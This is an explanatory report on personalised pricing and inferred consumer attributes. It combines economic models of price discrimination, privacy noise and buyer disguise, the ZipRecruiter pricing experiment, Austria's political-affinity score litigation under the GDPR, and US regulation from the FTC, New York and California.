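Labels can also help consumers if the price without them is high. Suppose that 80% of customers would pay 100 and the other 20% would pay 60. Without labels, the seller charges everyone 100, and consumers get no surplus. If labels are right 80% of the time, half of the people labelled "low" would pay only 60, and the seller earns more by offering that group a price of 60. Revenue per customer rises from 80 to 83.2, and consumer surplus per customer rises from 0 to 6.4. All of that surplus goes to high-valuation customers wrongly labelled "low". With perfect labels, the seller would earn 92 per customer, and consumers would again have no surplus.

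Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out how far this can go for a single seller. They prove that extra information about consumers can produce any division of the gains that meets three conditions:

- Consumers' surplus is at least zero, because nobody pays more than their valuation.
- The seller earns at least as much as it would from the best uniform price, because it can always ignore the information.
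- The two together don't exceed the total value that consumers place on the product, less the cost of making it.

On a graph of consumers' surplus against the seller's profit, these conditions form a triangle. In the market where 80% have the high valuation, the seller can earn anything from 80 to 92 and consumers can get anything from 0 to 12, as long as the total is at most 92. In the half-and-half market, consumers can get at most 20, which they already get when the seller charges everyone 60, so no label could give them more.

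In an earlier version, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) explain how to divide the market to benefit consumers most. In the 80% market, one group contains all the low-value customers, who are 20% of the total, and as many high-value customers as possible while the seller is still willing to charge the group 60. The limit is reached when 60% of the group would pay 100, so the group includes another 30% of all customers. These high-value customers each save 40, which averages 12 across all customers. The remaining 50% pay 100, and the seller still earns 80 per customer.

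A platform that wanted to help consumers could in principle release its data in this form. But it would have to assign people with the same valuation to different groups at random, and Bergemann and colleagues point out that consumers would still have a reason to misreport their valuations. The result covers every possible way of dividing a market, but it doesn't show which divisions a real profiler's data would produce. A profiler that works for the seller also has no reason to choose the division consumers would prefer.

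### Why noise does not always help consumers

Adding noise to a seller's data may not protect consumers, even if less accurate labels can leave them with more surplus. *The Limits of Price Discrimination Under Privacy Constraints* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect depends on how the seller responds. The paper starts from Bergemann and colleagues' model, in which the seller sees the mix of valuations in each group of customers. It adds a privacy mechanism that, with probability β, replaces the true mix with a random one. The seller knows β but not which mixes have been replaced.

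With two valuations, the seller's response is simple. A random report has an average high-value share of one half, so after seeing a reported share, the seller expects the true share to be

(1 − β) × reported share + β × ½

Noise moves every estimate towards one half, and whether this raises or lowers prices depends on the gap between the valuations. Suppose the valuations are 100 and 30. The seller charges a group 100 whenever it expects more than 30% of the group to have the high valuation. If β is above 0.6, the random part alone adds more than 30 percentage points to the estimate, so the seller charges every group 100 whatever the report shows.

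The table gives the possible outcomes, calculated from Fallah and colleagues' formulas, when half of customers have each valuation. The ranges cover every way of dividing customers into groups.

| Chance of a false report (β) | Seller charges 100 if reported share exceeds | Consumers' surplus | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 to 15 | 50 to 65 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 1.8 to 11.1 | 49 to 61 |
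| 0.4 | 17% | 2.3 to 6.5 | 48.7 to 57.7 |
| Above 0.6 | Always charges 100 | 0 | 50 |

A little noise guarantees consumers some surplus, because the seller sometimes offers a low price to the wrong group. It also lowers the maximum surplus they could get, because the seller becomes more willing to risk charging the high price. With enough noise, consumers get no surplus, so a regulator that kept adding noise would first raise the guaranteed minimum and then reduce it to zero.

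The opposite happens when the valuations are close together. With valuations of 100 and 60, the seller charges 100 only if it expects more than 60% of customers to have the high valuation, and noise pulls its estimates below that. Once β is above 0.8, it charges everyone 60. In the market where 80% of customers have the high valuation, consumers would then get 32 each on average, compared with the 12 possible without noise.

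That last figure depends on Fallah and colleagues' unusual assumption that the seller doesn't know the overall mix of its customers and starts out thinking every mix is equally likely. They chose this because knowing the overall mix would itself reveal something about each group. But a real seller could learn from its own sales that most customers will pay 100, and it would then charge 100 however noisy the reports about particular groups were. The general lesson, that noise changes the seller's pricing as well as its knowledge, doesn't depend on this assumption.

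### Buyers who add the noise themselves

Consumers can also create noise on purpose. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rich customer who buys a cheap water bottle instead of a slightly better, expensive one to avoid looking rich when it matters more. In the paper's model, high-value buyers can send the signal of a low-value buyer, at a cost to themselves and to the seller.

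Suppose that a disguise costs the buyer 10 in the half-and-half market with valuations of 100 and 60. If the seller uses signals, an undisguised high-value buyer pays 100 and gains nothing, while a disguised one pays 60 and gains 30 after the cost of the disguise. All high-value buyers therefore disguise themselves. The signals then carry no information, so the seller charges everyone 60, as it would have without them. Each high-value buyer gains 30 instead of 40, and the disguises also impose a cost on the seller.

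When high valuations are more common, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that disguise leaves buyers better off. In the 80% market, their formula gives the share of high-value buyers who send the low signal as

(0.2 × 60) ÷ (0.8 × 40) = 37.5%

These buyers are 30% of all customers. Together with the 20% who really have low valuations, they form the same mixed group as in Bergemann and colleagues' construction, and the seller is only just willing to charge that group 60.

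This conclusion is doubtful, however, because if the seller looks at every signal, each disguised buyer gains 30 and each honest one gains nothing. More buyers would therefore want a disguise, and once they had one, the seller would charge the whole group 100. Buyers would be equally content with or without a disguise only if the seller offered 60 to just a quarter of the people with a low signal, so that the average saving of 10 matched the cost of a disguise. High-value buyers would then do no better than with a uniform price of 100. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that buyers' payoffs in their simulations may settle below the predicted level, because several pricing strategies are equally profitable for the seller.

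A seller can earn more by promising to ignore signals most of the time. In the half-and-half market, if the seller checks only a quarter of them, a disguise saves an average of 10 and costs 10, so buyers have no reason to use one. The seller earns 65 per customer instead of 60. High-value buyers still get 30 on average, the same as with a disguise, so the seller keeps the whole gain.

The promise works only if buyers believe it, but on any given day the seller would earn more by using every signal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a seller that learns only the most profitable response to buyers' current behaviour can end up profiling everyone, after which buyers learn to hide. They suggest that a data broker could make the promise credible by publishing how often each seller requests data.

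### Friends who stop talking

In Lin and colleagues' model of two friends who both value a product highly, silence from either one gets the second buyer a lower price. This can leave both friends worse off. Suppose, for example, that high and low valuations are 100 and 60, and that a conversation is worth 45 to each friend. If one goes silent while the other keeps talking, the silent friend loses 18 of that value and the other loses 27. Neither knows who will buy second, so the lower price is worth an average of 20 to each. Going silent therefore makes a friend 2 better off but leaves the other 7 worse off. In equilibrium, each goes silent 10% of the time, and their average payoff falls from 45 to 44.3.

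The loss here is small and not inevitable. Lin and colleagues find that awareness can hurt buyers when one friend's silence harms the other more than the friend who goes silent. When the gap between the valuations is large, the seller also becomes less predictable, sometimes charging both friends the same price whatever it has learned, which gives them less reason to hide.

Two friends with high valuations can be unable to hide them if the seller knows that a third friend has a low valuation. In the model, people with low valuations talk only to others like them and have no reason to pretend, so the third friend's silence towards the other two reveals their high valuations. Knowing such a friend can raise the seller's revenue by up to 27.3%. Knowing a friend with a high valuation may add no revenue, because the other two can stop talking to that friend and appear to have different tastes.

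### Scores that follow a buyer

In these models, hiding can't push the price below what low-value buyers would pay. Hiding can help a buyer more when they buy many units from a series of sellers. Bonatti and Cisternas (2019), in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination*, study a consumer whose purchases feed into a score, which each new seller uses to estimate willingness to pay and set a price. Buying a lot today raises the score, which raises tomorrow's price. A consumer who understands this buys less, so today's seller has to lower its price.

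Suppose a woman would normally buy 20 − P units at a price of P, and the product costs nothing to make. The seller's best price is 10, she buys 10 units, and her surplus is 50. Now suppose each unit she buys today will cost her 2 in higher prices later. She would then buy only 18 − P units, so the seller's best price falls to 9 and she buys 9. Her surplus today rises to 58.5, because she saves 1 on each of the nine units, which is more than the surplus she loses by not buying the tenth.

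Whether a consumer gains overall from the discount depends on how much more she pays later. Bonatti and Cisternas find that consumers with a high average willingness to pay benefit from the scores, since they buy the most units at the lower price. A naive consumer, who doesn't connect today's purchases with tomorrow's prices, gets no discount and pays more as the data improve.

Sellers would prefer consumers not to hold back on purchases, and the best way to achieve this is to use a score that gives old purchases more weight than Bayes' rule would. Such a score is a worse guide to what someone will pay now, so prices respond less to it at first. Consumers then have less reason to distort their purchases, so the data become more informative and the seller can profit from the weighting, even though it looks like poor statistics.

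Consumers do worse if they can't see their own score. In a 2022 post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, Bonatti and Cisternas explain that someone who knows her score can recognise a price that is too high for it and refuse to buy. Someone who doesn't know it takes a high price as a sign that her score is high and that prices will stay high. She then expects to buy little in future, so she has less to gain from holding back now, and sellers can charge her more. She can be worse off than a naive consumer. Telling people that scores exist may do harm unless they can also see their own.

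In *Price Discrimination With Manipulable Observables*, Tan finds that a seller that makes personalised offers in secret can divide buyers into only a few broad groups, because finer groups would lead buyers to alter the data it relies on. If the seller has to post its prices openly, every buyer pays a personalised price, though this doesn't always leave buyers worse off. A rule that made scores visible could therefore have quite different effects from one that made prices visible.

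Efforts to influence a score can also be useful in themselves, as when people drive carefully or repay loans promptly to look like good customers to insurers or lenders. Liang and Madsen (2020) show in *Data and Incentives* that data on similar people can weaken or strengthen this incentive. If a company learns about a driver's lasting habits from people who resemble them, the driver's own record matters less, so they have less reason to make an effort. If the data instead reveal shared bad luck, such as roadworks on a common route, the company can allow for it, and the driver's own record counts for more.

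### A pricing experiment at ZipRecruiter

All of these results depend on what people would really pay, which a seller can test by quoting random prices. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) did this with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to find job applicants. The customers were small firms, typically with fewer than 50 employees. Information about them came from a registration form rather than tracking, so the experiment tests personalised pricing but not online profiling.

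In August and September 2015, 7,867 of these firms reached the payment page for the first time. ZipRecruiter showed each one a randomly chosen price, either its usual $99 a month or one of nine others between $19 and $399. Dubé and Misra then used the firms' answers about their location, the job and the benefits on offer to predict how each firm would respond to any price. They fitted the model 100 times with different random weights on the firms, and chose prices that maximised expected profit across all 100 versions. A seller that relied on a single best estimate would have ignored the uncertainty in these predictions, which simpler methods badly understated.

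The first finding was that ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little. Even without personalisation, a uniform price of $327 would have raised its revenue per prospective customer by 55%. The table compares that uniform price with personalised prices, using the model's estimates. Serving another customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is close to profit.

| Pricing | Revenue per prospective customer | Customers' surplus |
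|---|---|---|
| $327 for everyone | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised, no limit | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised, at most $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Without a price limit, personalised prices raised profit by 19% and reduced customers' surplus by 25%. As in the two-type example with q at 0.7, customers lost about three times as much as the seller gained. But about a quarter of the personalised prices were above $399, the highest price tested in the experiment, and one reached $6,292. The size of the loss therefore depends on the model's predictions for untested prices. ZipRecruiter's managers wouldn't go above $499, and with that limit profit rose by 8% while customers' surplus fell by only 2%.

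Dubé and Misra checked the predictions in a second experiment that autumn. Among new small firms, those quoted $99 brought in an average of $22.57 each, those quoted $249 brought in $37.79, and those quoted personalised prices of up to $499 brought in $41.59. The model had predicted all three figures fairly well. Personalised prices brought in 10% more than the $249 price, but if the two policies were equally profitable, a gap that large would turn up about 7% of the time.

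In the first group of firms, 63% had a personalised price below $327. Dubé and Misra conclude that most customers benefited, particularly smaller firms and those offering fewer employee benefits. If a dollar matters more to customers who get little surplus, personalised pricing could count as an improvement.

Whether most customers gain from personalised pricing depends on what the seller would otherwise have charged. ZipRecruiter never charged everyone the $327 used in that comparison, and adopted a price of $249 instead. The median personalised price was $277, so more than half of the firms would have paid more than $249, and all of them would have paid more than the original $99. Compared with a uniform $249, personalised prices capped at $499 reduced customers' surplus by 11%.

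The experiment also involved much less disguise than the theoretical models predict. Firms had good reason to answer truthfully because ZipRecruiter used the same answers to find them suitable applicants. They also had no easy way to discover that prices varied. A shopper who can easily clear a browsing history or open a second account might behave differently.

Dubé and Misra also used their model to test limits on data. They divided the firms' answers into six groups, such as state and job category, and calculated prices using different combinations of them. Every combination left customers worse off than the $327 price, and several left them with even less surplus than when ZipRecruiter could use all the answers. Withholding data from a seller, like adding noise to it, therefore had an uncertain effect on customers.

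Estimates for ride-hailing show a similar pattern with smaller losses. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes a model in which a platform sets prices according to each rider's sensitivity to price and waiting time. Compared with uniform pricing, the platform's profit rises by about 8% and riders' surplus falls by 2 to 3%, although 62.5% of riders are better off. The riders who lose out are those willing to pay more for a shorter wait. The prices are simulated, so the figures don't show how riders would react if they found out that someone else was paying less for the same trip.

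## Law on inferred attributes: Austrian party scores and US pricing rules

In the pricing models, a legal limit on data only makes the seller's profiling less accurate. Real laws can also forbid an inference, require a company to disclose it, or give the person it describes a right to correct it. A dispute over political labels in Austria tested several of these rules, although the labels didn't come from online traces.

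### Party scores for a whole country

Österreichische Post, Austria's postal company, also sells addresses to advertisers. From 2017 it estimated how interested each person would be in advertising from each of five political parties. *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2020/04/0032*, a decision by Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2021), describes the method. Polling institutes ran anonymous surveys that asked people about their interest in election advertising and their age, education, income and home area. The company divided the population into groups by the same demographic characteristics, and used the surveys and regional election results to estimate how likely each group's members were to be interested. It then assigned each person their group's result for each party, stored as "very low", "low", "high" or "very high". It didn't ask for anyone's consent.

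Such a score is a base rate for people with similar characteristics. Suppose that 15% of all adults want a party's leaflets, but 30% of one group of 1,000 do. If the company labels that group "high", people with the label are twice as likely as the average adult to want the leaflets (a lift of 2), so the party needs half as many leaflets to reach each interested person as it would if it mailed adults at random. But 700 of the 1,000 people with the label don't want the leaflets. The word "affinity" also suggests support for a party, while the surveys measured interest in its advertising, which an undecided voter might have too.

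### The lawyer who asked for his file

The privacy campaigner Max Schrems explains in *Legal Analysis* that one of the people with a score, an Austrian lawyer, asked the company for his data and learned that it had given him a high affinity for the right-wing populist Freedom Party (FPÖ). The company had not sold his score because he had joined a list of people who don't want advertising mail. The lawyer called the label insulting and shameful, and sued to stop the processing and for €1,000 in compensation.

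In a parallel case brought by the Austrian data protection authority, the company argued that its scores weren't personal data. According to a ruling on the legal database JUSLINE, it argued that the score was an average and didn't characterise any individual member of a group. The Federal Administrative Court rejected this in November 2020. BDK Advokati's *Austria*, a law firm's summary, says the court did so because the company had attached the score to a named person, it intended advertisers to treat people differently because of the score, and some people received party advertising as a result while others didn't. The court also held that a probable political opinion belongs in the same protected category as a known one.

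Austria's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in the lawyer's own case. According to the law firm CMS, the court held that the score was sensitive because it attributed a political opinion to him, and unlawful because he had not explicitly consented. The same reasoning would apply to an accurate score, so a lawyer who did vote for the FPÖ could also have stopped the processing.

In 2021 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the authority's formal declaration that the processing had been unlawful, because the authority had no power to issue such a declaration in an investigation it had started itself. It could still forbid the processing. The authority had also fined the company €18 million, and the company challenged the fine. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, about 2.2 million profiles were affected, so the fine came to roughly €8 per profile.

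### Compensation for a label nobody else saw

The lower courts refused the lawyer's €1,000 claim because they did not consider his distress serious enough, according to the Austrian consumer association VKI (2023). The Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allowed courts to set a threshold of seriousness.

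The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in May 2023, in case C-300/21. Its press release, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right to compensation* (2023), lists three things a claimant must show: a breach of the GDPR, some damage, and a causal link between them. The damage can be emotional and doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. National courts decide how much compensation to award.

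The lawyer therefore had to prove some distress, though it didn't have to be severe. This makes compensation a weak remedy for false profiles, because someone who never learns about a label can't be upset by it. The sums are also small and hard to predict. A court in Feldkirch had awarded €800 in a similar claim against the company, but slides by Janisch (2023) show that an appeal court in Innsbruck took a different view in 2020. The slides also describe a man who received €500 because a company had not properly answered his request for his data, which left him "massively annoyed". Schrems expected most awards for unlawful processing to be no more than a few hundred euros. Few people would sue for that, although even €100 for each of 2.2 million profiles would total €220 million.

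### Rights over an inference

The lawyer knew what to object to only because of the right of access, which lets people in the EU see the personal data that a company holds about them, including its inferences.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have inaccurate data corrected. If the nurse whose son borrows her tablet lived in Vienna, she could ask a platform to correct a record that lists her age as 16. For adverts, she could more simply object to the use of her data for direct marketing, including any related profiling. The company would then have to stop, and she wouldn't have to show that anything was wrong. For many other uses, a company can continue despite an objection if it has strong enough reasons.

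The strictest rules apply to sensitive data: ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. A company may process these only with explicit consent or under another exception. Age, income and willingness to pay are not on the list, so a seller that estimates what a customer would pay faces the ordinary rules, unless its estimate relies on something like a health condition.

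### Sensitive facts revealed indirectly

The Austrian company's scores named political parties, but many traces are sensitive only because of what someone can infer from them. The Court of Justice ruled on such data in case C-184/20 in August 2022. A Lithuanian law required certain people who received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. The published parts could include the name of a spouse or partner, which can reveal the declarant's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

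Two later judgments applied this idea to commercial data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the ban can apply to data about visits to websites or apps related to sensitive subjects, whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company wanted it. In 2024 the court held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. If the nurse orders medicine for her son, her order is still protected, even though a profiler would be wrong to conclude that she was ill.

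These judgments cover errors well, since a false inference about someone's health can harm them as much as a true one. But it isn't clear where the category of sensitive data ends. Kosinski and colleagues predicted sexual orientation mostly from Likes for popular pages with no obvious connection to it. If every trace that slightly changes the odds of a sensitive attribute counts as sensitive, almost all browsing data do. A narrower reading would protect such traces only when a company uses them to infer a sensitive attribute, or when the connection is fairly direct. An early draft of the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the GDPR would have limited most of the sensitive category to data that reveal a trait directly, but the published proposal left that out.

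The EU also restricts what companies do with inferences. Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, a platform may not show adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, even if the user consents. Nor may it show adverts based on any profiling to someone it knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor. The smallest platforms are exempt, and the rules don't cover prices or leaflets sent by post. A separate law on political advertising, in force since October 2025, bans the use of profiling with sensitive data to target political adverts online.

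### Can a probability be inaccurate?

Suppose a company estimates that each of 100 people has a 70% chance of supporting a party, and 70 of them do. The scores are well calibrated, and they aren't false for the other 30 people, because a 70% chance implies about 30 exceptions in every 100. One of the 30 can't disprove their score by showing how they voted, just as a dry day doesn't disprove a forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

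The record can become false if the company drops the number. If it stores "supporter" for all 100 people, 30 of the entries are wrong. "High affinity" is harder to classify. It could mean the person is more likely than average to be interested, or more likely than not. In the earlier leaflet example, "high" stood for a 30% chance, so the first reading is true and the second is false. A party deciding where to send leaflets might understand that "high" means above average, but the lawyer reading his own file had no reason to.

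This fits the GDPR's wording, under which the accuracy of data depends on their purpose. A group average may be accurate enough for choosing addresses but far too inaccurate to show what a particular man believes.

A score can also give the wrong probability. The company might have put someone in the wrong group because it had an old address, or used surveys from before a party's support collapsed. Its scores might also be badly calibrated, so that only 50 of every 100 people with a 70% score support the party. Nobody could discover poor calibration from their own file, because that requires comparing many people's scores with whether they support the party.

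Two well-calibrated scores can differ for the same person. For example, 30% of men of the lawyer's age in his district might be interested in a party, but only 10% of the lawyers among them. Both figures would be correct for their groups. A rule that required only calibration would let the company keep the 30% figure, even though the 10% figure also accounts for his profession, which the company could know.

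An objection is itself new evidence. Suppose the company's estimate is 70%, and that 90% of people who don't support the party deny supporting it, as do 20% of those who do. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a denial is

(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 34%

A company that still records 70% is ignoring evidence it has. So a right to correction can make sense even if the score was reasonable when the company calculated it. The GDPR also lets people complete a record with their own statement. The drawback, as with ChatGPT's age checks, is that the lawyer would have to tell the company something about his politics to correct its guess.

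### Accurate profiles need more data

The Austrian scores were crude partly because they used so little information about each person. Likes would probably have worked better, since the American model that used them ranked a Democrat and a Republican correctly in 85% of pairs. But the GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need, and its rules on sensitive data would make such a profile harder to justify. A company that collected people's Likes to improve its guesses could meet the accuracy requirement while doing more damage to their privacy.

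The company can comply with both duties by leaving the entry blank, because the duty of accuracy applies only to data it keeps. A blank entry does little harm when the purpose is to send leaflets, since the party can send them to everyone in a district or to no one.

Leaving an attribute blank is less useful when a company has to treat people differently based on it. A platform can't apply the ban on profiling minors for adverts without some idea of who is a minor. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms don't have to process extra personal data to find out, which protects privacy but leaves some minors unrecognised. The Act also sets no probability for "reasonable certainty". In the earlier ChatGPT example, two thirds of the accounts flagged at the middle threshold belonged to minors, and a platform could plausibly argue that this isn't certain enough.

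A broker can't find out whether its labels are wrong more often for Hispanic people unless it knows which people are Hispanic, and that is itself sensitive data. The EU's AI Act permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in certain high-risk systems, under strict conditions, but most advertising profiles aren't part of such systems.

### What US regulators know about pricing

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has instead looked at what sellers do with personal data. In 2024 it voted 5-0, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, to order companies that provide pricing tools to hand over information. It published its first findings in January 2025.

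*FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) reports that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to help tailor their website prices to each shopper. The data used included where shoppers were, what they had browsed and how long products sat unbought in their carts. In one of the FTC's examples, a shopper profiled as a new parent sees more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results.

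This example involves an inferred attribute, but it is hypothetical. It also describes a change in which products the shopper sees first, and each thermometer could still cost the same for everyone. The findings show that sellers could buy tools for this kind of profiling, but not how many shoppers paid more because of an inference or how often the inference was right.

The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) acknowledges that the extent of personalised pricing "is not well understood" and that its effects on consumers are unclear. Its evidence on those effects includes Dubé and Misra's ZipRecruiter experiment, which used customers' answers on a form.

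In late October, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. The agency also wants to know how companies that employ gig workers use personal data to set pay (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, and they don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to reply (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*), so the answers are due around mid-December. They could provide the first direct evidence from large sellers of how often an inferred attribute changes a price.

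### Disclosure instead of a ban

In the spring of 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told senators that a statement on personalised pricing might follow. The FTC published the statement for comment in August, after a 2-0 vote. Ferguson said then that the agency lacked the authority to ban the practice in all circumstances. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, it can act against unfair or deceptive conduct.

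The FTC's proposed statement applies where people reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, as they do in a shop. A seller that personalises such a price should clearly disclose that it has done so, on what basis, and with what types of data. Failing to do this would probably count as unfair or deceptive. The FTC takes no position on whether personalised prices can be unfair even when fully disclosed. The statement wouldn't be binding, so the agency would still have to prove in each case that a seller had broken an existing law.

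Several of the FTC's examples concern inferred attributes. In one, a hotel raises its price because personal data suggest that a guest is travelling to a funeral. In another, a food delivery company charges more to people it believes are less able to leave home. Other examples start from a recorded fact, such as that a ride-hailing customer has no competitor's app installed, but the company still has to infer that the customer is less likely to compare prices. The FTC offers the examples for discussion and doesn't accuse any company of these practices.

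The FTC reasons that a higher price may be unfair if customers can't reasonably avoid it. They might be unable to avoid it, for example, because they can't find and correct wrong information about themselves. The FTC compares this with credit reports. When a lender charges someone more because of a credit report, it must tell them, and they can dispute mistakes in the report.

The proposed disclosure would give customers less than that. The FTC thinks it would probably be enough for a seller to say that it had estimated a customer's willingness to pay from past purchases on the same account, if that were accurate and complete. The FTC's statement doesn't list the estimate itself among the things to disclose. The nurse might learn that her purchases affect her price, but not that the seller has taken her for a keen gamer with money to spend.

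The FTC expects informed customers to protect themselves by using private browsing, choosing another shop or not buying. Such self-protection is most realistic when there is another shop to choose. In Lin and colleagues' pricing game, which has a single seller, knowing about the profiling left most users worse off.

### Objections from both directions

Consumer groups want more than the FTC has proposed. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) had asked in February for a rule that makes disclosure mandatory. Truth in Advertising argues in *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) that disclosure isn't enough. In a statement quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports called the draft encouraging but said that shoppers shouldn't have to read detailed disclosures on each item to avoid a higher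 price. Her objection seems fair for groceries, since someone may buy forty things at once.

Critics of regulation are more worried that limits could end discounts people depend on, or even raise prices, according to Ars Technica's *Personalized pricing is “abhorrent,” but FTC limits may increase costs, critics say* (2026). *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026), from the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, prefers the statement to an earlier proposal for a binding rule, partly because the statement has no legal force of its own, but criticises it as "one-size-fits-all" guidance.

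The ZipRecruiter experiment showed that whether personalised prices count as discounts or surcharges depends on the price the seller would otherwise charge everyone. The FTC's inquiry might not reveal that price.

### New York's notice and other state laws

Since November 2025, New York has usually required sellers to display a notice when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price. The notice must read "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The National Retail Federation, which represents American shops, sued, arguing that the law violated sellers' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

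The notice gives shoppers little to act on because its wording is the same for a discount and a surcharge and doesn't identify the data the seller used. A shop that gives a lower price to people in one postcode may have to display the same words as one that has guessed a customer's income. So even a complete count of these notices wouldn't show how many sellers use inferred attributes. Since 2022, sellers in the EU have also had to tell online customers if they have personalised a price through automated decision-making.

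Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey have gone further by passing laws that ban companies from using personalised pricing, and 24 states have proposed similar measures, according to IAPP. A ban avoids having to explain an inference to the shopper, but regulators still have to detect personalised pricing, which can be difficult when a price changes several times a day for ordinary reasons.

### California's rights and the brokers who ignore them

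California regulates inferences more directly. The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences that a company draws to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask for their data are generally entitled to see these inferences, even if the company produced them itself. The company can withhold its formula if the formula is a trade secret. People may also ask a company to correct inaccurate information.

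California's right to delete originally applied only to data collected from the person, so a broker could delete someone's browsing records and keep what it had concluded from them (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Without Remedy*). The Delete Act of 2023 closed much of this gap for data brokers. Californians can use a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, to send one request to every registered broker. Since August 2026, brokers have had to act on these requests every 45 days and delete inferences along with most other personal data.

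Before that obligation began, Gueorguieva and colleagues checked how well brokers followed the existing rules. They examined the privacy policies of all 522 registered brokers in 2025 and tried the request process at 250 of them. Only 9% of the brokers had published all the required figures on the requests they received. An estimated 43% didn't let people exercise all six of their rights, and 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it. One broker made people solve eight puzzles in a row to opt out of the sale of their data.

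The table shows which rights people used in 2024. For each type of request, it gives the median number among the brokers that published a figure.

| Request | Median per broker |
|---|---|
| Do not sell my data | 30,265 |
| Delete my data | 7,037 |
| Show me what you collect | 10 |
| Show me what you sell | 2 |
| Limit the use of sensitive data | 0 |

Very few people ask to see their records, so few can know whether a broker's inferences about them are wrong. Opt-out and deletion requests are more common, partly because some services send them on behalf of many customers. The table omits requests to correct data because the Delete Act doesn't require brokers to report them, which Gueorguieva and colleagues call a possible oversight. The figures therefore don't show how many false inferences brokers have corrected.

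Asking brokers for data may not help much anyway. Brokers that reported such requests said they had fulfilled 73% of them, but only 22 of the 454 brokers in van Kempen and colleagues' test sent any data. The first figure comes from the brokers' own counts and the second from a single person's experience, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the brokers' account.

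For many people, deletion is probably a better remedy than correction, because they don't have to find the error or give the broker the correct information. Deletion also removes accurate inferences, which is a loss only if the person benefited from them.

Enforcement is weak, however. Brokers face fines of $200 a day for failing to register or to delete data on time, but Gueorguieva and colleagues found no fine for failing to publish the figures on requests. Californians generally can't sue a broker over these rights and have to complain to the state's privacy agency instead. The agency has begun to penalise companies that obstruct requests. In March 2026 it fined Ford $375,703 for making people verify their identity before they could opt out of the sale of their data.
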